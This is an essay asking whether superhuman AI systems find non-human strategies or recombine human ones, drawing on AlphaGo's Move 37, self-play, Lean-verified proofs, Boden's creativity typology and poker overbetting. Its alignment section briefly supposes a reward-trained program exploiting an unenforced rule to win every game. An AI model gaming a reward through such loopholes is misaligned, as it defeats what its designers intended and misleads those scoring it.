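# Do superhuman AI systems find non-human strategies or recombine human ones?

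## How AI systems come by their strategies

Some AI systems now play board games better than any human, and others prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. Researchers disagree about where the ideas behind these successes come from. Some think the systems find ideas that no person had, and perhaps none would have had. Others think they combine what people already knew, only faster and more persistently.

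Both views have cases that seem to support them. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played a move so odd that Go players suspected its operator had made a mistake. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the episode in a collection of 26 such surprises. A different kind of surprise came when an AI proved a fifty-year-old conjecture that in almost any network one can choose a set of loops that together run along every link exactly twice. Scientific American reported that the proof needed few new ideas. It combined methods that people had already tried and got a bit more out of them.

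The word "strategy" covers both cases if it means any reusable way of reaching a goal, such as a line of play, a proof method, an algorithm or a way round a security system. Recombination means combining known parts in an arrangement nobody has tried. "Superhuman" means better than the best humans at a stated task, so a superhuman Go program may be unable to play draughts.

In games, researchers establish superhuman skill through matches against top professionals. Being first to solve an open mathematical problem is weaker evidence of such skill, because it depends on how hard people had tried and in which direction. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about points in the plane at distance one from each other. The Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough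 yet*) that people had probably held back because they believed the conjecture. She thinks the experts who gathered to study the AI's answer would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one.

### Imitation and search

The most direct way to give a system a strategy is to show it human examples. Engineers train a neural network on records of expert games until it assigns high probability to the move the expert played in each position. The result is a policy, which gives a probability for each possible move in any position. Almost everything in the policy comes from human play, including its openings, habits and shared blind spots. The training data contain the experts' moves but not their reasons. The network can still outplay many of the people it learned from, because other players' good moves tend to outweigh one player's mistakes. In a position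 that nobody has met before, it plays roughly what people would have played.

A base model is the text equivalent, a language model trained only to predict the next word in a vast body of mostly human writing.

Tree search finds moves by calculation. The program tries a move, then each reply, then each answer to that reply, and compares the outcomes. It needs the rules and a way to score outcomes, but no human games. However, there can be too many branches to search them all. *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2026) gives the example of a ten-step proof with a hundred choices at each step, which has 100 to the tenth power possible paths. Designers therefore usually combine search with a policy that picks out the branches worth exploring. In AlphaGo, the policy proposes moves and the search plays out hypothetical futures from them. If the search looks far enough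 ahead, it can find that a move the policy rated as unlikely is the best one, which is one way a program that began with human games can move beyond them.

Asvin G. also uses an old puzzle to illustrate a limit of search. The task is to determine whether dominoes, each covering two squares, can tile a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. A program that searches through placements can fail millions of times, and its failures give almost no information about whether some other arrangement would work. Colouring the squares settles the question. Each domino covers one square of each colour, but the missing corners share a colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no tiling exists. The colouring is a new concept rather than a better placement, and it makes a new kind of step possible.

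He argues that AlphaGo's concepts stay fixed throughout a game, and a language model's throughout one stretch of reasoning, so neither can invent the colouring while working on the puzzle. This is plausible for AlphaGo, which can only choose among legal moves, but less obvious for language models. A model that reasons in writing can write down a definition it has never seen and use it ten lines later. Much of the dispute is about whether such a definition counts as a new concept or just another combination of old ones.

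### Trial by reward

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, and actions that earn a reward become more likely. Game programs use a form called self-play, in which the system improves by playing against copies of itself. The results of the search in one game change the system's policy for choosing moves, which then guides the search in the next game. AlphaGo learned from human games first and then improved by self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and started with only the rules, the definition of a win and the general design its engineers had chosen.

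A small game shows how imitation and trial by reward can lead to very different strategies. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of ten, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Suppose that in records of a thousand games between beginners, the first player opened by taking three counters 700 times, one counter 290 times and two counters only ten times. A program that imitates these records will usually open by taking three, which loses to a good opponent. The opponent takes three of the remaining seven, leaving four, and can then take whatever the program leaves on its next turn.

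Suppose a second program learns by self-play, starting from random moves. It first learns to take all the counters when one, two or three are left. Four counters are then a lost position for the player to move, so moves that leave the opponent four begin to win, and the program makes them more often. Once it plays those endings well, leaving eight begins to win too. From ten counters, the program learns to take two, the opening that beginners hardly ever chose. It has arrived at a general method (always leave a multiple of four) from the rules and the reward alone.

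The order of events matters in this example because leaving eight counters doesn't help a player who does not yet know what to do with four. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, describes self-play in a similar way in an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote. He says the system stacks "micro discoveries" on top of each other, millions of times over. A strategy that the system has almost no chance of finding at the start of training can become reachable through a series of small steps, provided that each step improves its results.

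None of this guarantees that the result is new. The rule about multiples of four is centuries old. Dharna and colleagues give a research example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other in any single round but both do better if both cooperate. Programs that learned independently kept betraying each other. In 2018 researchers gave their programs a model of how the opponent learns, and the programs arrived at tit-for-tat, a strategy people had already studied for decades, which opens by cooperating and betrays only in answer to a betrayal. In 2022 a follow-up system, M-FOS, learned a form of extortion, in which one player ties the two scores together so that whenever the opponent gains, the extortioner gains more. Human theorists had published this strategy only in 2012. M-FOS learned it without access to their work, and would have been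 credited with the discovery if it had been built a little over ten years earlier.

Evolutionary search also works by trial and score, but it changes candidate solutions directly, whereas reinforcement learning changes how a player chooses its moves. The method keeps a population of candidates, which may be computer programs, circuits or antenna shapes. It scores them all, throws out the worst and makes new candidates by altering and combining the survivors. People supply the language for writing candidates, the scoring function and usually some starting examples, but not a plan. In newer versions, a language model writes the alterations. The model brings in a great deal of human knowledge, which makes it harder to trace where any particular trick came from.

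### Reward on top of human text

The systems that prove theorems and write software mostly combine imitation with reward. Engineers first train a base model on text. They then give it problems, let it write many attempts at each, and check the results with an automatic procedure called a verifier. Further training makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the successful attempts. People supply the text, the problems and the verifier, but they don't have to supply worked solutions to these problems, so the model can solve them in ways that nobody has shown it.

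It is hard to tell how far reward training can take a program beyond the human play it learned from, as the game with counters illustrates. The program that imitates beginners opens by taking two counters about once in a hundred games. If it is trained further by reward, a thousand practice games give it about ten chances to learn that this opening is good, and it will come to use the opening more often. But if the beginners had never taken two, and the program gave the opening a chance of one in a billion, it would never try the move in any practical amount of training, and reward cannot strengthen a move that is never tried. Reward training of a language model may therefore do little more than bring out what the human text already made possible. Or it may build, in small steps, towards strategies that the base model would practically never have written. Researchers disagree about which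 description fits present systems.

### Verifiers, Lean and where the results cluster

In a game, the rules are the verifier, because they determine who has won. For software, it is often a test suite, a set of inputs with known correct outputs. For mathematics, the most important verifier is Lean, a programming language for writing out statements and proofs in full so that a computer can check them. The checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from earlier results.

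The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, a prominent advocate of Lean, told Fortune (2026) that language models tend to bridge gaps in a proof with plausible-sounding filler and that, unlike a human colleague, they risk no reputation by being wrong. Lean rejects proofs with such gaps. When an AI result on the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about polynomials, came out in July 2026, its proof had passed the check in Lean before Buzzard woke up.

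He also said in July that AI could not yet produce a delicate proof of 150 pages. But on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and passed several independent checks. Alpöge did not release a human-readable version.

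A verifier establishes that a proof proves the formal statement, but people must still check that the statement means what they think it means (Popular AI, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, 2026). Sometimes the formal version is a little weaker than the announced one. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), this is true of OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing belief about how slowly computers must solve certain logic puzzles.

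Most of the clearest superhuman results come from games, mathematics and programming, largely because computers can check attempts quickly in these fields. Suppose that training takes ten million attempts. If a computer can check each one in a second, a thousand computers will finish the checking in under three hours. If each attempt needs an hour of an expert's time, the checking takes about 5,000 working years. A system can be wrong 9,999 times in 10,000 and still succeed if the verifier rejects the failures, so it can try strange ideas that human experts would dismiss, even though most of them are wrong.

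Part of the pattern may be an artefact of measurement, though. It is hard to show that a system is superhuman when its results are hard to check, so the published record leans towards fields where performance is easy to score.

### Why the answer matters for alignment

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Many people who work on it hope that AI will solve research problems they have been unable to solve, and many fear that it will find exploits. An exploit is a way of scoring well or defeating a system that the designers did not intend and may not have foreseen. Both the hope and the fear depend on how far a system can depart from the human material it starts with. They are also hard to separate because, as Dharna and colleagues argue, the same optimisation produces both breakthroughs and exploits. The counter game is a small example. If the programmer had forgotten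 to enforce the limit of three, the program that imitates beginners would have kept playing like a beginner, but the program that learns by reward would sooner or later have taken all ten counters on its first move and won every game in which it went first.

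## Four senses in which a strategy can be non-human

Someone who calls an AI's strategy non-human may mean that no human is known to have used it before the AI did. This is a claim about history, and a single record of earlier human use would refute it.

People who call a strategy non-human may mean that the system did not get it from people. A strategy is without human ancestry if it has an essential part that nobody can trace to earlier human work. This depends on where the system got the part, so a system that works out an old human trick for itself has not inherited it, even if the two versions look the same. The rules of a game don't count as ancestry either, because they define the problem without specifying a strategy.

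A strategy is out of human reach if people would not have found it unaided in any realistic time. It is beyond human understanding if experts cannot grasp why it works even after studying it.

These four senses are easy to confuse. The fact that no professional has played a program's move doesn't imply that nobody could have found it or can explain it, though people who call the move alien may come to think so. Some invented cases show that a strategy can be non-human in any one of these senses without being non-human in the other three.

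A hospital's scheduling program combines two methods it learned from textbooks to solve a rota problem that nobody had bothered to solve. The solution has not been recorded before, but humans devised both methods, any good scheduler would have found the solution in an afternoon, and everyone can see why it works.

The program that taught itself the counter game did not learn its rule (always leave a multiple of four) from people, so in that program the rule is non-human in origin. But people have known the same rule for centuries and can explain it to a child.

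Suppose that ten years ago a computer tried a hundred billion sequences of standard laboratory steps and found one that makes a certain drug cheaply. Chemists have used the sequence ever since and know what each step does. If a new AI model proposes it today, the sequence is out of human reach, because nobody would have found it without a machine, but it is also old, well understood and made of ordinary chemistry. It is old only because the earlier computer had already found it. When a machine is the first to find a strategy that is out of human reach, the strategy is normally new to the record as well.

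Finally, a strategy can be non-human in the sense that it is beyond human understanding. For example, a foundry might have cooled its bells by the same odd routine for two centuries. Its workers arrived at the routine by trial and error, and metallurgists who have studied it cannot say why it makes the bells ring better. A program that learned from the foundry's notebooks could then recommend a strategy that humans invented and use every week but do not understand.

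The four claims also need different evidence. Searching the literature helps establish whether a strategy is new, and knowing what the system learned from helps establish whether the strategy derives from human ones. Deciding whether it was out of human reach requires a judgement about what people would have done, like Melanie Matchett Wood's guess that experts would have disproved Erdős's conjecture if they had looked for a counterexample. Whether people understand a strategy can change as experts keep studying it.

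### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The philosopher Margaret Boden developed the best-known classification of new ideas. Her *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. Her example in *Creativity in a Nutshell* is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl has been creative, even though Shakespeare made the comparison first.

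Being new in history is the same as being new to the record. Being new to the thinker is closer to having no human ancestry, but it is a weaker condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) reports Maria Kronfeldner's view that creativity requires not having copied. Newton's calculus was creative whether or not Leibniz invented it first, because Newton did not take it from him. But Newton built on much earlier work in mathematics, so his calculus had human ancestry in the sense used here.

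Boden then divides creativity into three kinds, by how the idea comes about:

- **Combinational** creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists compared the atom to the solar system.
- **Exploratory** creativity finds something new inside an existing style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space. The rules of the style already allowed the idea, but nobody had got to it.
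- **Transformational** creativity changes or drops one of those rules, so that ideas become possible which were impossible before. Boden's favourite example is the chemist Kekulé. Chemists assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, and he proposed that benzene is a ring.

Boden thought in 2009 that combination was the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for computers. A program can combine ideas at random, but it needs vast knowledge of the world to pick out the valuable combinations, and no program had that knowledge then. Language models have since acquired much of it from text, so this part of her account is now dated.

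Boden's best example of a machine transforming something came from a team at the University of Sussex, who used evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces its own regular signal. The search instead produced a crude radio receiver that picked up the signal from a nearby computer monitor. The circuit was a counterexample to critics' argument that no AI system could acquire a new kind of sensory ability, because its designers fix in advance what it can detect. It also shows how loosely Boden's kinds match the four senses. Nobody had built the idea of an antenna into the search, so the trick had no human ancestry. But people had been building radios for a century, and the team later worked out how this one functioned.

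The looseness matters when researchers use the typology to play down what AI has done. *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) held that these models might at most reach combinational or exploratory creativity, because they rely on the data they learned from. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classes AlphaGo's famous move as exploratory and reserves "transformational" for things like relativity and non-Euclidean geometry. Even if both are right, an exploratory strategy can still be new to the record, out of human reach and beyond human understanding. It can also be without human ancestry if the explorer learned by self-play. A strategy that combines human parts does have human ancestry, but it can still be non-human in the other three senses.

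Boden concedes that exploration and transformation have no clear boundary, since even a trivial rule change allows something that was not allowed before. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, separates the rules that define a space from the technique a searcher uses to move through it. An idea inside the space can therefore be unreachable until the searcher changes technique, even though the rules stay the same. Changing a rule, meanwhile, may let in only one unimportant idea. Wiggins concludes that transformation is itself exploration, but of possible sets of rules.

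Boden replies that transforming, unlike exploring, changes the original rules. This is true, but it doesn't tell us which rules count. Wiggins's separation of rules from techniques is more useful here because it describes a strategy out of human reach as one that the rules permit but human techniques don't lead to.

Luke and Cronin drop the hard boundary in *Transformation Is All You Need*. On their account, Kekulé could always have thought of a ring of carbon atoms, but the idea was so unusual that he was unlikely to. Transformation changes which ideas a searcher is likely to reach. They also raise the possibility that, if people need such shifts mainly because of limited memory and fixed habits, a computer with neither limitation might reach the same ideas by plain search.

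The philosopher David Novitz raises a further objection, which Gaut and Livingston report in *The Creation of Art*. Charles Goodyear dropped one substance after another into liquid rubber until he hit on vulcanisation. This changed how everyone thought about rubber, yet Novitz denies that it was creative. Whether or not he is right, the case shows that blind trial can change a field, so knowing that an AI system "only searched" doesn't tell us how far its result departs from what people knew. *Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) argues that Boden's vocabulary keeps AI looking like a mere tool, because each kind of creativity she describes is easily recast as "sophisticated search" and then as "not really creative". This complaint is about how academics use the typology, so it could be fair even if the typology were correct.

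### The argument that everything is recombination

A common argument would settle the matter without looking at any strategies at all. Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

1. A language model learns everything it knows from human work.
2. So whatever it produces is an arrangement of parts that humans supplied.
3. An arrangement of known parts is a recombination.
4. A recombination is not a non-human strategy.
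5. So a language model cannot produce a non-human strategy.

*Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026), an essay on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, argues that a language model reorganises old knowledge or finds new routes under given rules, and that even its standards of what is reasonable come from its training data.

Step 1 is doubtful because a model trained with rewards has also learned which of its own attempts passed the verifier, information that no human text contained. Experiments are needed to determine how much this adds.

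The main problem is the word "part" in step 2. If parts can be arbitrarily small, the step is true but shows nothing. Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity is an arrangement of letters and symbols that physicists were already using in 1904, and any mathematical proof is an arrangement of elementary logical steps. With parts that small, every human discovery is also a recombination, so the argument would equally prove that people have never had a new idea.

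If the parts have to be larger, such as techniques that experts have named, the claim is interesting but no longer follows from step 1. A system that has read descriptions of ten thousand techniques may build a new one from smaller pieces, as the inventors of those techniques did. Someone has to examine the strategy to find out whether the system did this.

Kekulé's ring structure for benzene can correctly be described as either a combination or a transformation, depending on the size of the parts considered. It combined two familiar ideas, since chemists knew about chains of carbon atoms and everybody knew what a ring was. It is also Boden's standard example of transformation.

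Step 4 also fails, or nearly fails. A recombination can be new to the record, out of human reach or beyond human understanding. So even if the rest of the argument were sound, it would rule out only strategies without human ancestry.

Experts can still compare AI results with human results by describing both in parts of the same size and asking which contain more that is new. By this measure, human work is less novel than the argument suggests. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) cites a study which found that half of US patents in the 1800s combined older technologies in a new way, and that over three quarters of recent ones do. *The Variance Paradox* (Ghafouri, 2025) collects similar views from several fields, including the economist Joseph Schumpeter's account of progress as "new combinations". Einstein, the usual example of a thinker who did more than recombine ideas, called his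 own thinking "combinatorial play".

In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Brian Uzzi and colleagues studied how scientific papers combine existing knowledge, using the pairs of journals that each paper cites together. The most cited papers tended to combine mostly conventional pairings with a few unusual ones. So showing that an AI proof joins known methods does not distinguish it from good human research. That would require showing that the best human work contains some kind of element that AI work lacks.

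### How much room recombination leaves

Recombining known techniques can still mean searching a very large space. Suppose a field has 10,000 known techniques and a solution needs three of them. There are 10,000 × 9,999 × 9,998 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 × 10¹¹, possible sets, not counting the many ways to put the same three techniques together. A mathematician who spent one hour on each set would need about 83 million working years, while a thousand computers each checking one set per second would finish in a little over five years.

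Jones lets a recipe use any number of ingredients. Each ingredient is either in or out, so N ingredients give 2^N recipes. With 300 ingredients, there are more recipes than atoms in the observable universe.

Most of these combinations are worthless. Jones repeats a remark attributed to the economist George Akerlof, who granted that the number of combinations is huge but asked whether most of them aren't "like chicken ice cream". The economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of growth around this problem. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), new ideas come from crossing old ones, much as a research station crosses varieties of plants, and the capacity to turn possible ideas into something usable ultimately limits growth, rather than the supply of ideas.

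Jones's mathematics shows how inefficient blind recombination is. Suppose researchers try recipes at random, each with a quality independent of the rest. After K tries, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is roughly 1 in K, almost regardless of how quality varies. If very good recipes are as rare as in an exponential distribution, the quality of the best one found grows only with the logarithm of K, so going from a million tries to a trillion roughly doubles it.

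A machine that only tries more combinations than people can will gain less from its speed than one would expect from the raw numbers. But a machine that has also learned which combinations are promising no longer draws at random, and a fast verifier eases the limit that Weitzman identified. The number of possible combinations doesn't show that any valuable strategy is out of human reach, since experts skip most combinations for good reasons. It does remove the reason to think that a system restricted to human parts must stay close to what humans have done.

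### Searching with fixed concepts and forming new ones

All of this assumes a fixed list of techniques, but the list can grow. Adding one technique to a field of 10,000 creates about 50 million new sets of three, each including the new technique.

Asvin G. distinguishes two ways a concept can help. An implicit concept changes which of the available steps a searcher tries first. AlphaGo's sense of a promising move is implicit because it doesn't change the list of legal moves. An explicit concept adds a new step. His main historical example is the puzzle of the seven bridges of Königsberg, which asked for a walk that crosses each bridge exactly once. Each failed attempt ruled out only one route. Euler noticed that a walker who enters a piece of land must also leave it, so every piece except the first and last needs an even number of bridges. All four pieces in Königsberg had an odd number.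 Counting bridges this way settles this puzzle, and every other puzzle of the same type, in seconds.

Euler's concept was also made of old parts, since people could already count and already knew what a bridge was. So a new concept can be a recombination of old ones. Asvin G. defines a concept as anything that reshapes the search. We can therefore test for a new concept by asking whether the searcher can now do in one step something that was previously hopeless, which is a better test than asking whether the parts are new.

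He wrote that AI was not yet proving deep theorems, but that stopped being true in 2026. He also thought that present systems cannot form explicit concepts while working on a problem. People can test this view by looking in the new proofs for definitions that serve the same purpose as Euler's.

The distinction also affects whether people can understand a strategy. Once Euler had named his concept, anyone could learn and use it, but an implicit concept stays in a network's weights, and there may be no definition to pass on. Strategies that rest on implicit concepts are the most likely to be beyond human understanding, even when every move is familiar.

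### Hassabis's tests

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed tests meant to require more than recombination, such as inventing a game like Go. Google DeepMind (2026) wrote that AlphaGo's famous move was a glimpse of original thinking, but that true invention would mean creating a game as deep as Go.

Of the four senses, the test of inventing a deep game covers only whether the result is new to the record. A system could pass by combining parts of human games, and people have already invented deep games themselves. In Boden's terms, the test requires creating a new space, whereas AlphaGo explored an existing one. However, a program can easily generate new sets of rules, and it is harder to tell which of them make a deep game, so the test is largely one of judgement.

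The other test is whether a system can reach relativity from earlier knowledge, and it has two versions. In the version that Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported, the system learns only what people knew up to 1911 and must arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In the version that 虎嗅网 discusses, the knowledge stops at 1901 and the system must arrive at special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. Hassabis treats success as a mark of artificial general intelligence, which he now expects within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

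A system that passed would produce nothing new to the record, out of human reach or beyond human understanding, since Einstein found these theories and students learn them. The test is about ancestry, because the cut-off date guarantees that the system did not copy Einstein's decisive step. But a pass would not prove that the step had no human source. Special relativity gives up the idea of a single time shared by everyone, and a cut-off of 1901 lets in an 1898 essay in which Henri Poincaré had already questioned what it means for distant events to happen at the same time.

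Some expect language models to fail. In *LLMs can’t jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that Einstein had too little data to infer the premises of general relativity from observation, and could not deduce them because deductions start from premises. Einstein therefore had to leap to a new explanation. Zahavy thinks language models are structurally unable to make such a leap, although they could plausibly work out the consequences if someone gave them the premises. The essay on 虎嗅网 predicts that a model would notice the clash between Newton's mechanics and the fixed speed of light, and then patch the old framework.

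These are predictions, and the word "structurally" is too strong. A model that writes down many candidate premises and works out what follows from each is already guessing at explanations. Researchers would have to test whether it would ever guess the right ones and recognise them without a verifier for physical theories. Spektrum's *Grenzen des maschinellen Entdeckens* reports that they have begun testing this with models trained only on historical texts.

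They will have to be careful about what they ask the model. Boden describes a family of programs called BACON, which rediscovered Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from old experimental data. Its programmers had told it to look for mathematical relationships, simplest first. Boden points out that the original scientists' great achievement was to ask whether nature follows mathematical patterns at all. Similarly, if a model trained on text up to 1901 is asked "what if time is not absolute?", the prompt already contains much of the discovery.

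## Moves no human had played: Go, poker and Diplomacy

Games avoid some of these difficulties. Researchers don't ask a Go program questions, so they can't give away the answer in the wording, and the rules determine who wins. Many professional games are also recorded, so researchers can check what people had played before.

### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Players count lines from the edge. In *Innovations of AlphaGo*, Baker and Hui (2017) repeat a saying that the fourth line brings influence, the third brings territory and the second brings only defeat. Influence means the effect of stones on the area around them.

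A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone. According to Go Magic's *Katatsuki*, players typically use it to reduce that stone's influence rather than to attack it. The opponent usually pushes along underneath and takes territory at the edge, while the other player builds a wall facing the centre. A row of stones on the third line encloses two points of territory per stone, and a row on the fourth encloses three. So a shoulder hit on the fifth line, against a stone on the fourth, can give the opponent 50% more territory than one on the fourth line, against a stone on the third. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver says players learn from a very young age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line.

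In the second game of the 2016 match, Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, played White and placed a stone on the fourth line on the right side of the board. AlphaGo answered with a shoulder hit on the fifth line. In *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, Regan (2016) recalls first seeing it as a beginner's move that let White firm up the whole right side. The commentator Michael Redmond had expected AlphaGo to support some stones lower down. Lee had 95 minutes left and spent more than 15 of them on his reply.

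Google reported after the match that, on DeepMind's data, a human had a one in 10,000 chance of playing Move 37. This number measures how likely the people whose games AlphaGo had learned from were to play the move, not whether they could have found it if they had looked for it. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which won him that game, also had a one in 10,000 chance, and he found it under time pressure. So the estimate cannot show that no human could have found Move 37.

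The stone helped Black because it faced the centre and the top of the board as well as the right side. Lee chose to defend the top, and Regan explains that late in the game Lee had to fall back two rows from the line he could have held on the right. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, adds that a probing move AlphaGo had played much earlier than professionals would made sense once it played the shoulder hit, and that Black got ten points of territory there.

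Silver says Move 37 won the game, but Regan cites expert commentary that put Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards, although AlphaGo reportedly estimated that it had a steady lead in the closing phase. Later, stronger programs are probably a better guide. The main developer of one of them, KataGo, writes in the online discussion *What was so great about Move 37* that the program's evaluation barely changes through the move and the next two or three. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options that were about equally good, so although Move 37 was a good move that shocked people, it didn't decide the game.

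A sceptic can go further and say that the move was hardly new. The shoulder hit was already a named technique, AlphaGo had learned from human games, and it only played the shoulder hit one line higher than usual.

The sceptic is right that the technique came from people. But every move in Go places one stone on one point, so no move can look like a large departure when described that way. Asking whether anyone had played there in that exact position doesn't help either. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) found in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* that 99% of opening sequences have left the historical record by move 21, so almost any move 37 is new in that trivial sense.

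According to KataGo's developer, professionals lacked the intuition that giving up the extra row of territory could be worthwhile in this kind of position. A recent KataGo network, which learned from self-play, gives the move a probability of about 25% before it does any search. That is 2,500 times DeepMind's estimate of the chance that a human would play it. In AI Sensei's analysis of the whole game, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo makes one other exchange first and then plays the same move. AlphaGo's advantage was therefore in how it valued positions, which is closer to what Asvin G. calls an implicit concept than to a new kind of move.

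Silver says the idea was outside human knowledge of the game. He cites the players' shock rather than a search of old games, so his claim is plausible but unproven. KataGo's developer puts the move in the same category as the surprising moves of top professionals. He thinks programs have superhuman intuition for such moves, but that some of a top professional's moves would surprise strong amateurs in a similar way.

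### AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences

AlphaGo Zero is a cleaner test because it was trained without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tracked its corner play during training in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Human players have developed standard corner sequences, called joseki, that they consider reasonable for both sides.

After three hours of self-play, the program chased captures greedily, much like a human beginner. At ten hours, the corner move it played most often was still weak. At 47 hours, it most often played the 3-3 invasion, a sequence common among professionals that starts with a stone three lines in from both edges. It later switched to a variation of that sequence unknown to human players. The paper charts five human joseki that the program found for itself. Silver later made the stronger claim that it found all the joseki humans played,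 then discarded some in favour of its own.

None of these sequences were derived from human play, even those that match it exactly, because the program had no humans to copy. The later variations had also never appeared in recorded games.

A new sequence can be an old one with some moves left out. The version of AlphaGo that had learned from human games also favoured an early 3-3 invasion. Baker and Hui explain that professionals considered this invasion unsuitable for the opening because the textbook sequence gives the opponent too much influence on the outside. AlphaGo left out some of the textbook exchanges, which players had apparently not thought worth doing for centuries. This made its corner slightly less secure, but it kept the territory and gave the opponent much less in return. By April 2017, at least one professional had tried AlphaGo's version in an official game.

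Some evidence also suggests that AlphaGo Zero's play as a whole differed from human play. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero also learned skills in a different order from humans. Ladders, long zigzag captures that can cross the whole board, are among the first things human beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. Ladders require exact calculation many moves ahead, which KataGo's developer says is still the weakest point of Go programs. Human professionals still occasionally outcalculate these programs in sharp tactical fights.

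### How professionals responded

Shin and colleagues studied how human play changed after these games became public. They analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For each position, KataGo chose a move and estimated the chance of winning after its move and after the professional's. The professional's move scored 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo estimated a 52% chance of winning after its own move and 49% after the professional's, the professional's move scored 97.

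Each game's novelty score was 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence found in no earlier game. A game that first produced a new sequence at move 10 scored 50, and one that did so at move 20 scored 40.

The quality of professional Go play hardly rose between 1950 and 2016. Then it climbed sharply, and players began making previously unrecorded moves earlier in their games. Before the change, novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after controlling for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards this gap shrank by about 0.52 points, so novel moves were only slightly worse than others.

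Professionals did not improve only by memorising what the programs played. Quality also rose among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and it rose between moves 21 and 50, where nearly every position is new. Shin and colleagues also added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database and dated them just before the programs' arrival. If players had been copying such games, their moves would no longer have counted as new, but the trend in novelty hardly changed.

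The study does not establish that novelty caused the improvement, and Shin and colleagues leave the question open. KataGo's developer offers another explanation, that players can now check any move within seconds and correct their mistakes. The study also uses KataGo to measure how well people play, so a professional who adopts openings that KataGo rates highly will score better even if, as its developer suspects, small opening advantages matter little in games between humans.

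For the question of human reach, I would put more weight on the flat stretch than on the rise that followed.

By this measure, professionals barely improved in 66 years, despite having prize money and rivals to beat. Much better play was apparently hard to find without a stronger player to learn from. In the first ten moves, however, quality seems to have risen slightly and then fallen back during the 1980s. Shin and colleagues suggest that players may have found better openings, failed to see their value and dropped them, in which case they lacked feedback rather than ideas.

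In a laboratory experiment for *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) paid 1,155 people to pick ten-step routes through networks in which each link added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each, which goes against most people's instincts. Players worked in groups of eight over five generations, and each new generation could watch players from the one before.

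In the all-human groups, one person in 600 found the best strategy. In 15 other groups, three of the first eight players were programs, and all later players were human. The programs practised on 1,000 networks in five minutes, while people practised on six in the same time. People learned the strategy from the programs in all 15 groups, and in nine of them they kept it until the last generation.

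Brinkmann and colleagues call the strategy effectively beyond human reach, though they add that it was exceedingly rare rather than impossible to find. One in 600 people found it, and a large population with more than a few minutes to practise would probably have discovered it, so the programs' advantage was mostly experience. The result shows that a strategy can be hard to find but fairly easy to learn. This also fits chess, where grandmasters have learned concepts that researchers extracted from a program.

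### Options that people had rejected

In poker and Diplomacy, some of the most surprising machine strategies used options that people knew about and had learned to avoid.

Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em in 2017. Dharna and colleagues quote an interview in which Noam Brown, who led its development, describes how it overbet. With $100 in the pot, humans would usually bet between $25 and $100, or $150 if they felt adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Professionals holding the second-best possible hand would spend five minutes wondering whether it was bluffing. The professionals lost even though the researchers gave them a log of all Libratus's hands at the end of each day.

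Such a large bet can work because it lets a player bluff almost as often as it holds the winning hand, without giving the opponent a profitable call. If the pot holds $100 and Libratus bets $100, calling costs $100 and can win $200, so a call is profitable if more than a third of such bets are bluffs. If Libratus bets $10,000, calling costs $10,000 and can win $10,100, so a call is profitable only if more than about 49.8% are bluffs. The large bet only works with the right mixture of strong hands and bluffs, because opponents will soon fold every time to a player who overbets only with strong hands.

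Brown says that strong players had ignored overbets because they associated them with bad players, who bet everything for no reason. Overbets were therefore already known, but balanced overbetting was not part of top-level play at the time. It has since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

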